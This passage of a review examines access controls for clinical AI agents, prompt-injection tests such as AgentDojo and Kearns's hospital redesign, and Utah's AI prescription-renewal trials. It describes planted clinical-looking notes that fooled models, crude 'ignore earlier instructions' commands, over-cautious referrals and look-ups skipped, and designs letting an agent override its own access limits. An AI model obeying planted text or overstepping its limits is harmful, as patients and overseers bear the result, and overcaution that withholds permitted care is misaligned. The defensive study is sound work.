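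A model can instead infer the access policy from each request. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which creates a new agent for each task and deletes it afterwards. One component passes on only the personal data that the task seems to need, and the system adjusts its sharing rules based on how earlier tasks turned out. A separate firewall with fixed rules checks incoming and outgoing messages.

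AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 4.34% of the time on average, compared with about 44% without a defence. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, which does not match its detailed results.) Without an attack, AgentSandbox completed 82.00% of tasks and the undefended agent 83.81%. With a simpler defence, in which the model picked its tools before it started, 8.90% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only about 71% of tasks, apparently because the model sometimes left out a tool it later needed.

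Under mandatory access control, neither the user nor the agent can change the rules. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, labels every tool, agent and database in advance and tracks how information flows between them. One rule prevents content from an unfiltered source from leading an agent to use sensitive tools. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, but none succeeded against SEAgent. None succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, either. The two AgentDojo experiments had different set-ups, so their results don't show which defence is better.

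SEAgent raised two false alarms in a test of ordinary tasks. In both, an agent read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That might be acceptable for an encyclopaedia, but a hospital would face the same choice about referral letters. Labelling them unfiltered would stop the agent from drafting an order based on one, while labelling them trusted would let an instruction hidden in a letter get past the rule.

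The overlap rule suggests a way to combine the three. An administrator sets the outer limits for each agent, mandatory rules block the most dangerous flows, and a model narrows access further for each request. If the model misjudges the task, the agent may get too little access or too much, but never more than the administrator's limits and the mandatory rules allow. The model should judge the task from the clinician's request, before anything in the record can influence it.

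### Tests of restricted agents in health care

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes the most detailed test in a medical application, one that writes reports on hospital visits, including Covid-19 cases with chest X-rays. In the original version, a single agent had every tool, and users could alter its instructions before they reached the server. Kearns redesigned the application using AI TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research firm Gartner.

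The redesign splits the work among four agents. A router agent decides which other agents to use and sees no patient data. A second agent finds the patient's records, a third compares X-rays without seeing names or other demographic data, and a fourth writes the report. A policy file lists the tools each agent may call, and the system blocks all other tools. The server now assembles the instructions, and a filter screens each request for phrases typical of prompt injection.

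Kearns tested both versions with five small, cheap models, using 800 reports and 500 attacks. Attacks hidden in retrieved X-ray records succeeded 31% of the time against the original and 10% against the redesign. For attacks in the free-text fields that staff fill in, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Successes against the original | Successes against the redesign |
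|---|---|---|
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis through text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

None of the three remaining disclosures revealed a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still issued the forbidden call and the policy file blocked it. These six cases are good evidence for a check outside the model, because the model itself did not resist the attacks.

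The size of the improvement is uncertain because the original version was unusually easy to attack, Kearns alone judged whether each attack had worked, and the attacks were grouped by goal after the results were in. The experiment also changed many things at once. The filter accounts for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that worked only against the original and the policy file for another 6, which leaves 31 that Kearns cannot attribute to any one control. The redesign also slowed every model by 5 to 72 seconds per report.

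A much larger test measured how well access rules and redaction protect identifying information. In *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*, a CAIS conference paper, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) ran their system 107,800 times on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The system grants access based on attributes, removes identifying details before and after the model processes the text, and keeps an audit log that users cannot alter. They tested different levels of authorisation and versions of the system without some of the protections. They found that the protections together substantially reduced the exposure of patient information and held up under prompt injection, while the system remained useful for authorised roles.

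The 2025 system by Neupane and colleagues is a forerunner of this architecture, and its early results show why the redaction has two parts. One part searches for fixed patterns such as social security numbers, and the other uses a language model to recognise names and other details in context. In 500 notes with 2,350 identifying details, patterns alone left 32, the language model alone left 24 and the combination left 3. But Neupane and colleagues also report that the combination caught 97.6% of the details, which would leave about 56, so the two figures must measure different things. The details were also synthetic, and real notes may contain more unusual ones.

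Redaction suits some agents better than others. In an example from the 2025 paper, the system removes a patient's name, age, diagnosis and year of diagnosis from a sentence. A billing agent might not need these details, but an agent that checks doses needs the age and the diagnosis.

### False data that the agent may read

Most attacks that tried to change the diagnosis through text fields still worked after Kearns's redesign. The agent that writes the report has to read those fields and state a diagnosis, so the attacks required no action that the policy forbade. Two planted texts that looked like a doctor's notes and dictated the probability of Covid-19 fooled all five models both before and after the redesign. The filter caught crude commands to ignore earlier instructions but let these notes through because they read like ordinary clinical text.

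Access limits also wouldn't catch an honest mistake. Suppose the family doctor's list names a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking in March. The medication agent has the right patient, the right scopes and a valid token, so every access check passes when it drafts an order for the wrong antidote. Narrower access wouldn't help, because the agent can't do its job without the medication lists.

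*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on agents, supports the same conclusion. In its medical tests, getting agents to violate privacy was harder than getting them to do something wrong but clinically plausible, such as ordering an expensive test.

A hospital therefore needs to verify facts without relying on the model. Kearns proposes that after the model has finished writing, ordinary software should copy values such as the X-ray program's result straight into the report. The software would then compare the model's text with those values and flag any disagreement for a person to review. Kearns has not tested this, and it would work only where a trustworthy value exists. The unconscious patient has two lists, with no obvious way to tell which is right. The EHR could at least show both lists next to the draft order, with their sources and dates, so that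 the doctor sees the conflict before signing.

### Does narrow access make agents miss important facts?

Clinicians often find the decisive fact where they did not expect it. An agent limited to medicines, allergies and laboratory results would not see a note about the patient's stroke last month, or a body weight that changes the correct dose. If nobody included these in the task, the agent could produce a draft that sounds confident but is dangerous. Utah's trial of AI prescribing has led to a dispute over the same issue.

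Some evidence supports this concern. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but when instructed to avoid them unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the look-ups its tasks required. Cautious instructions caused this, not a technical limit, but it shows that a model can be too restrained. A technical limit can also mislead an agent without anyone noticing. HL7 notes that an EHR may report that a search succeeded while leaving out results the app isn't allowed to access. An agent could then conclude that the patient takes no antidepressants when the EHR has hidden the entry.

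One reply is that extra access often adds nothing. Lee and colleagues found no clear difference in the completeness of answers between trials where the models opened unnecessary identifiers and trials where they did not. But few people would expect a patient's address to help with grading kidney disease, so this result is weak evidence about whether extra clinical facts help. In Kearns's test, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5% after the redesign, though each agent saw less data. Smaller tasks may have helped the models focus. The redesign changed too much else to establish what caused the improvement, but it does show that tighter limits need not make an agent less accurate.

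A hospital can limit an agent's access more strictly by patient than by type of data. Other patients' records will rarely help an agent treat the current patient, so the hospital can tightly restrict access to them with almost no harm to care. It can allow more types of data from the current patient's record, and have doctors and pharmacists decide which facts each task needs. For the medication agent, they would probably add weight, pregnancy and recent diagnoses.

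The agent should also state what it could not check. "No antidepressants among the entries this agent may read" is less reassuring than "no antidepressants", but it lets the doctor know to look in the other entries.

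## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown?

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve a programme in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Patients use a website run by the company Doctronic, not a hospital, but the trial tests the same controls on real prescriptions. The results published so far come from a phase in which a doctor approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so they describe an agent that only proposes prescriptions.

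### What the agent may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed the drug before, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The attached list names 192 drugs, from cough medicine to blood thinners, and contains no controlled substances or injectables.

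A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the agent approves the renewal, the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI system.

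The agent must pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, if the case is too complex, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians. But if the agent can't read the bottle or match the name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. This is a sensible barrier to fraud, but a patient with a smudged label and two tablets left would still need a doctor.

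### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement divides the trial into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from the agreement. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stricter test. Under the agreement, the checks cover 250 patients in total, across a list of 192 drugs. Many of those patients will take the same few common drugs, so the agent could start renewing some of the others on its own before a doctor has checked any renewals for them.

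The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. It also sets no deadline for the later reviews, so a patient could take an unsuitable drug for weeks before a doctor looked at the case. The state can end the agreement at any time, but it would need to know about a problem to act on it.

### The first five months

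Doctronic's main evidence before the trial was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care mostly involves new complaints rather than renewals of long-term medicines.

The state published results from real renewals in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agent passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time and too cautious 31% of the time. Per 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

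| What the agent did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The actual number of requests was probably much smaller. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither account gives a count. The trial was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, so if Doctronic kept to the agreement, the results cover at most 250 patients.

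When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals the agent recommended. This figure is biased in the agent's favor, because the second doctor could approve a recommendation that the first had questioned, but apparently never reviewed the ones the first had approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that doctors agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. Showing that would require two doctors to review the same ordinary cases independently.

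The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who have some reason to want the product to succeed. They also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a worrying blood test, the agent and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

Utah has started an independent review of its health care trials and announced the outside evaluators in October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). As far as is publicly known, the review has not yet produced results.

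The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the agent and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Some harm might go unreported because the patient's own doctor gets no alert about a renewal. Doctronic sends the information to Surescripts, where the doctor can find it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), but a doctor treating a side effect may not think to look there.

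There was no robust evidence of benefit at that point either. The office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could help the patients whom the agent now sends to a doctor unnecessarily. But the 91% agreement rate was measured on the cautious version. If the company changes which cases the agent approves, doctors will need to measure agreement again, especially on the cases it used to refer to them.

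### How much of the record should the agent see?

The agent relies on the patient's answers and the Surescripts record, and it may never see the EHR kept by the patient's own doctor. Critics of the trial considered this unsafe. In a memorandum of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | If the patient declines |
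|---|---|---|
| A: require more information | Retrieve the patient's EHR, or arrange a free telehealth appointment with one of its clinicians | No AI renewal |
| B: encourage it | Recommend the same two steps and record why a patient declines | The patient can still get a renewal |
| C: change nothing | Nothing new | Not applicable |

The office chose option B. It argued mainly that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is partly true, since the list excludes warfarin, lithium and digoxin, which usually require regular blood tests.

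But the list does include metformin and levothyroxine. The same memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and lists thyroid tests among the useful information an EHR may contain. The list also includes spironolactone and lisinopril, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on these drugs, so the list excludes only some of the medicines for which test results matter.

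The trial's results also weaken the argument. According to TechTarget, when reviewing doctors hesitated over a renewal, they wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results. An EHR would often contain this information.

The office added that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, but this review ends after 250 patients. It also pointed out that conventional renewals often get little scrutiny, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. That is a fair comparison with current practice, but it does not show that either method is safe.

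Its concern about access is more persuasive. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so they may have no useful record to retrieve. But they could have had the free appointment instead, so option A would have excluded only those who refused that too. Nobody knows how many would have refused, but the reasons that Doctronic collects under option B may help to show this.

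A middle course would fit least privilege better than any of the three options. To renew metformin, an agent needs the latest kidney test result and its date, but not ten years of clinical notes. The state could require that one result, from any source that has it, and send patients without a recent test to a doctor.

### New conditions for riskier drugs

The office did propose something close to this for a few drugs. It first recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. According to the state's slides, one drug has since come off the list, presumably flecainide.

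Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, would stay on the list under stricter conditions. Before each refill, the agent would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a doctor. The initial supply would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days, be reviewed twice a year after that, and have current laboratory results on file.

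Patients answering the questions can report only what they have noticed. Failing kidneys can cause apixaban and rivaroxaban to build up in the blood, often without early symptoms, so the laboratory requirement is probably the more important safeguard. The original list also included ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel. The memorandum does not mention ticagrelor, perhaps because the state had already removed it from the list.

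The office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. It also wanted to stop the agent from renewing short courses of steroids by itself. These conditions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the office's claim that the list already excluded drugs that need laboratory monitoring.

### The malpractice waiver

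Doctronic's terms of service included a waiver stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Under the terms, its services also created no doctor–patient relationship, and each claim was capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the waiver entirely and exempting AI renewals from the other two provisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. According to the slides, the terms have since changed to clarify liability.

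It is unclear who would compensate a patient harmed by a renewal. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, or against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is being its named prescriber. A prescription may therefore carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

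### What doctors objected to

The agreement provided for sharing the trial's results with the state medical board, but nobody had told the board about the trial. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, learned of it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such programmes before they start.

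The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every refill, News From The States reports. The state's AI office also says that Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before launch. That answers part of the complaint, but a review of the drug list is narrower than a review of the whole design. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' histories have often changed when they return after six months, and a drug that was once appropriate may no longer be. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but the agent cannot. The agent could ask for a home reading, but it would have to rely on the number the patient reports.

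Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer organisation, supported the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

Some critics accept the idea of AI prescribing but want a different route to approval. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI should meet rigorous standards similar to those for human doctors. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved system without the scrutiny the system first received.

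### First prescriptions and other trials

Utah has approved more trials, including one of Legion Health's agent, which renews psychiatric medicines. The agent may not handle controlled substances or antipsychotics, and it must refer any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the agent's rate of agreement with doctors to exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agent would have missed the first threshold with either its 91% agreement rate or the more generous figure of 97%.

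In October 2026 the state expanded the trial from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments for adults. The app chooses among pre-approved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can prescribe only products for the skin, and severe acne is outside its scope.

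| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent prescribes | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| A doctor checks before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |
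| Agreement needed to advance | No set score | Above 98%, then above 99% | None reported |

The choice of drug may matter more than whether the prescription is new. A wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a blood thinner renewed for someone with a bleeding ulcer, even though a doctor had already prescribed the blood thinner. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. This is the company's own figure and, like Doctronic's, it measures agreement rather than how patients fared.

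Two more trials, of August AI's agent for routine refills and an Expect Fitness programme that designs pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by early October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment. According to the state's slides, there are about 40 more proposals.

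Utah can waive its own rules for these companies, but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may count as a medical device, which could require permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It is also unsettled whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe these drugs. Doctronic considers its agent part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

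## When should an agent hand over to a human, and may it ever override its own limits?

Utah's prescription agent passes more than a quarter of its cases to a doctor, and the reviewing doctors thought almost a third of those referrals were too cautious. Patients can usually wait for a doctor when they want a refill but not when they are bleeding, so a hospital that uses agents in emergencies has to decide when an agent must stop and ask, how long it waits, and whether it may ever exceed its limits if nobody answers.

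### When an agent should stop and ask

The clearest reason to escalate is that the agent lacks a fact that could change the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) give examples such as kidney function, pregnancy, allergy details and recent laboratory results. They argue that an agent without critical information should often ask for it instead of recommending a treatment. They also think AI should never start, stop or substantially change certain drugs by itself, including blood thinners, insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, so an agent would have to hand over those cases even with all the data. The three work at a hospital in Costa Rica and offer this as a proposal, not a tested standard.

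A blocked record and a conflict between two sources are also good triggers, because ordinary software can detect both. Low confidence is harder to use, because the confidence score has to come from a model, which can give a wrong answer a high score. A hospital could treat low confidence as an extra reason to hand over to a human, but high confidence should not cancel any of the other triggers.

Agents may be better at noticing that something is wrong than at deciding what to do about it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients in Britain's public health service. Clinicians found that 206 of the patients had prescribing problems that needed action. The model flagged all 206, but it identified every problem correctly for only 121 (59%). For 50 of those 121, it proposed an action that was wrong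 or only partly right. This supports letting an agent raise concerns freely while a clinician chooses the response.

### What the human needs to see

If the agent only asks the doctor to approve more access, the doctor has to guess why. For the unconscious patient, a useful message would show that the family doctor's list and the pharmacy's list name different blood thinners, with the date of each. It would also say that the agent can't read a restricted medication entry and has not drafted an order. The message need not mention psychiatry, since the doctor will learn that on opening the entry and a passer-by might see the screen.

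Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues also want the system to disclose its assumptions and the guidance it relied on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can use this record when deciding whether to approve, change or reject a proposed order. The evaluation used past cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors would read the record or make better decisions with it.

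*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes building the message to the human from facts held by the software that grants access, such as the task and the data requested. If the agent wrote the message, an instruction planted in a referral letter could lead it to describe a needless request as urgent.

The doctor's reply also needs some detail. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what clinical agents did after someone intervened on their first error. After a bare rejection, the agents had resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 16–32% of cases, depending on the source of the records, compared with 24% after no intervention and 67–79% after a structured correction. But a new, potentially harmful problem followed 28–33% of the corrections, compared with 16–25% of the bare rejections. A doctor who corrects a draft should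 therefore check all of the next one, not only the part that was wrong.

### If nobody answers

There is little published guidance on how long an agent should wait for a human to respond. Parkinson and colleagues use a 30-minute limit, but only in an illustrative example with a coding assistant. After that, the request lapses and the agent gets nothing. Treating silence as a refusal makes sense for access to records, because a busy doctor who does not respond has not consented. But 30 minutes is far too long for a patient who may be bleeding into the brain, and refusing the request by default does not help that patient.

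A hospital therefore needs a time limit for replies at each level of urgency and a list of people to contact. The medication agent might wait two minutes for the emergency doctor, then alert the nurse in charge and the pharmacist on call, and then phone a senior doctor. Meanwhile it can continue work within its limits, such as keeping both medication lists on the screen. It should also show clearly that it has stopped to wait for an answer, because staff may otherwise think it has found nothing wrong.

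### Do clinicians catch errors in AI drafts?

Handing over to a human helps only if the human can spot the problem. Official guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded consultation, relies heavily on clinicians to do this. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that the guidance consistently requires clinicians to verify the drafts but differs on what they should look for.

Errors in scribes' notes may be common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to search for errors in notes from three scribes already in use, and two further models to try to refute each error. They confirmed 618 errors, and about a third of the notes had at least one. The count depends greatly on how strict the reviewing models are. Changing only the instruction to these models raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

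Clinicians seem to miss most such errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in drafts, and were about as likely to miss a false statement as an omission. In another study the paper cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. That is a good reason to display sources next to a draft, though clinicians who have to reread them save little time.

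If an agent got 10 of every 100 drafts wrong and doctors caught a third of the errors, about seven wrong drafts would get through. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. For example, if the medication agent and the doctor both trust an outdated list, they will agree on the wrong antidote.

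A wrong suggestion can also sway a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't describe any real product.

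Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging. In hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count the errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 that clinicians used had 0.27 errors each on average, while the 1,438 they discarded had 0.69. Clinicians evidently avoided many of the bad drafts, but a few types of subtle error, such as not recognising that a patient needed more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Clinicians can also easily ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas a doctor with a bleeding patient has less time to be selective.

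Better displays may help doctors catch an AI's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three cases, the advice contained a serious deliberate error. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, and a traffic light and accuracy rating that three other models produced for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light would presumably help much less with errors that all the models share.

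Software can also look for omissions by listing the important facts in a consultation and checking the note for each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that such a program flagged 52% of the real notes that had a confirmed omission. It also flagged 22% of the notes in which earlier reviewers had found no omissions, although some of those flags may have been correct.

### The cost of asking too often

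Every request an agent sends to a clinician takes up the clinician's time. If a hospital's agents send 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to answer, clinicians spend ten hours a day answering them. Agents may not make up for that time by drafting replies to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

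People probably also review requests less carefully when they receive them often. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has just approved nineteen harmless requests is unlikely to look closely at the twentieth. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious software can exploit this fatigue.

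Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure the workload before they introduce an agent and to give reviewers enough time and training. Combining requests also saves time and makes odd patterns easy to see. In an example by Parkinson and colleagues, a hijacked agent that should be summarising a list of software issues asks for 22 private code collections, and the owner gets one request instead of 22. Combining works for routine requests, but urgent ones can't wait for others, so a hospital should keep its urgent channel almost empty.

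### Only a clinician may override

In the most cautious design, the agent stays within its limits even in an emergency. A clinician who thinks the patient's care requires exceeding those limits uses their own override. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a similar design for agents that manage computer systems. A human operator must digitally sign each emergency override, and the agents never have access to the operator's credentials.

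An agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have, whether because of planted text, a fault or a false claim of emergency. The person who decides can also see the patient and will answer for the decision. But this person may be busy, and the patient may come to harm when the agent could have found the missing fact in one more step. One reply is that the patient would have waited just as long in a hospital with no agent. This is convincing when the agent is new, but less so if the hospital later cuts staff because it has the agent, or if doctors stop comparing medication lists themselves.

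A hard block may also lead users or agents to look for a way around it. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every refusal to come with a logged route to an override, but they do not specify who may use it. A clinician's break-glass override would meet their requirement.

### The agent asks for a short extension

An agent could instead request one extra permission, which a human grants for a few minutes. This design has the most support in the literature on AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for explicit authorisation whenever an agent gets wider access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes granting sensitive access only for the duration of the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. In the AgentSandbox design by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that requests data it doesn't clearly need may have to get an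 explicit justification from the user.

Parkinson and colleagues work out the details for agents in general. The owner sets a small baseline of access and a wider envelope. Within the envelope, the agent can borrow access for a limited time, at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent has to ask the owner only when the budget can't cover a request. Some combinations of access are forbidden altogether, and borrowing gets more expensive as the agent approaches one of them:

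cost multiplier = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent would have had during the session if the new request were granted. The main forbidden combination has three parts: text from an untrusted source, sensitive data, and the ability to send or change something. Counting the new request, the cost is 1.5 times the basic cost for one part and three times for two. The system always refuses a request that would add the last part.

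This rule would be awkward in a hospital because the medication agent may read a letter from outside, see the patient's medicines and write a draft order, which together are the forbidden combination. The hospital would need an approved exception, or a separate step that first removes anything dangerous from the letter. The proposal also puts a growing penalty on repeated requests, even those the system refuses. That slows down a hijacked agent, but a real emergency may also produce a burst of requests. The proposal has not yet had a real test, since its example comes from a short simulation.

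The weak point of any such design is a human who approves every request without scrutiny. A hospital can limit the damage by keeping each grant small, such as one entry for one patient for five minutes. But even a small grant can expose a secret permanently. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and they would require approval for each use, or ban use altogether, where misuse can't be undone.

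### The agent has narrow emergency powers

A hospital could also write down in advance when an agent may exceed its ordinary limits and what it may then do, much as a standing order does for nurses. Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI agents in emergencies, but parts of the idea exist. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that could carry out low-risk steps without approval for each one, provided that the hospital has approved the steps and set explicit policies. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must collect signed confirmations from three separate systems before it can prescribe a controlled drug: the health record, a drug-interaction checker and a register of prescribing licences. Each confirmation applies only to that request and soon expires.

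For emergency access to records in general, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* proposes basing the decision on verified evidence of the emergency. A hospital could combine such evidence with a waiting period for a human response. For example, an agent might be allowed to see the name and dose of a restricted drug if nobody has answered its request within two minutes and the ambulance service has recorded that the patient is unconscious.

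Fixed powers work even when no human responds, and the people who write the rules have time to think. Their rules will still miss some emergencies and cover some cases that only look like emergencies. The Philadelphia trial of a nearly hard stop showed that a short list of exceptions can delay treatment. But that list took away a power that doctors normally had, whereas a list of fixed powers gives an agent extra ones. If a case is missing from the list, the agent has to ask a clinician, as it would have without the list, so an overly broad list is more dangerous than an overly short one.

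### The agent overrides alone

In the most permissive design, the agent decides that an emergency justifies an override, and someone reviews the decision later. Doctors can already override access limits on many records this way, and computer scientists such as Povey have defended similar schemes for human users. As far as is publicly known, nobody has proposed this design for AI agents in hospitals.

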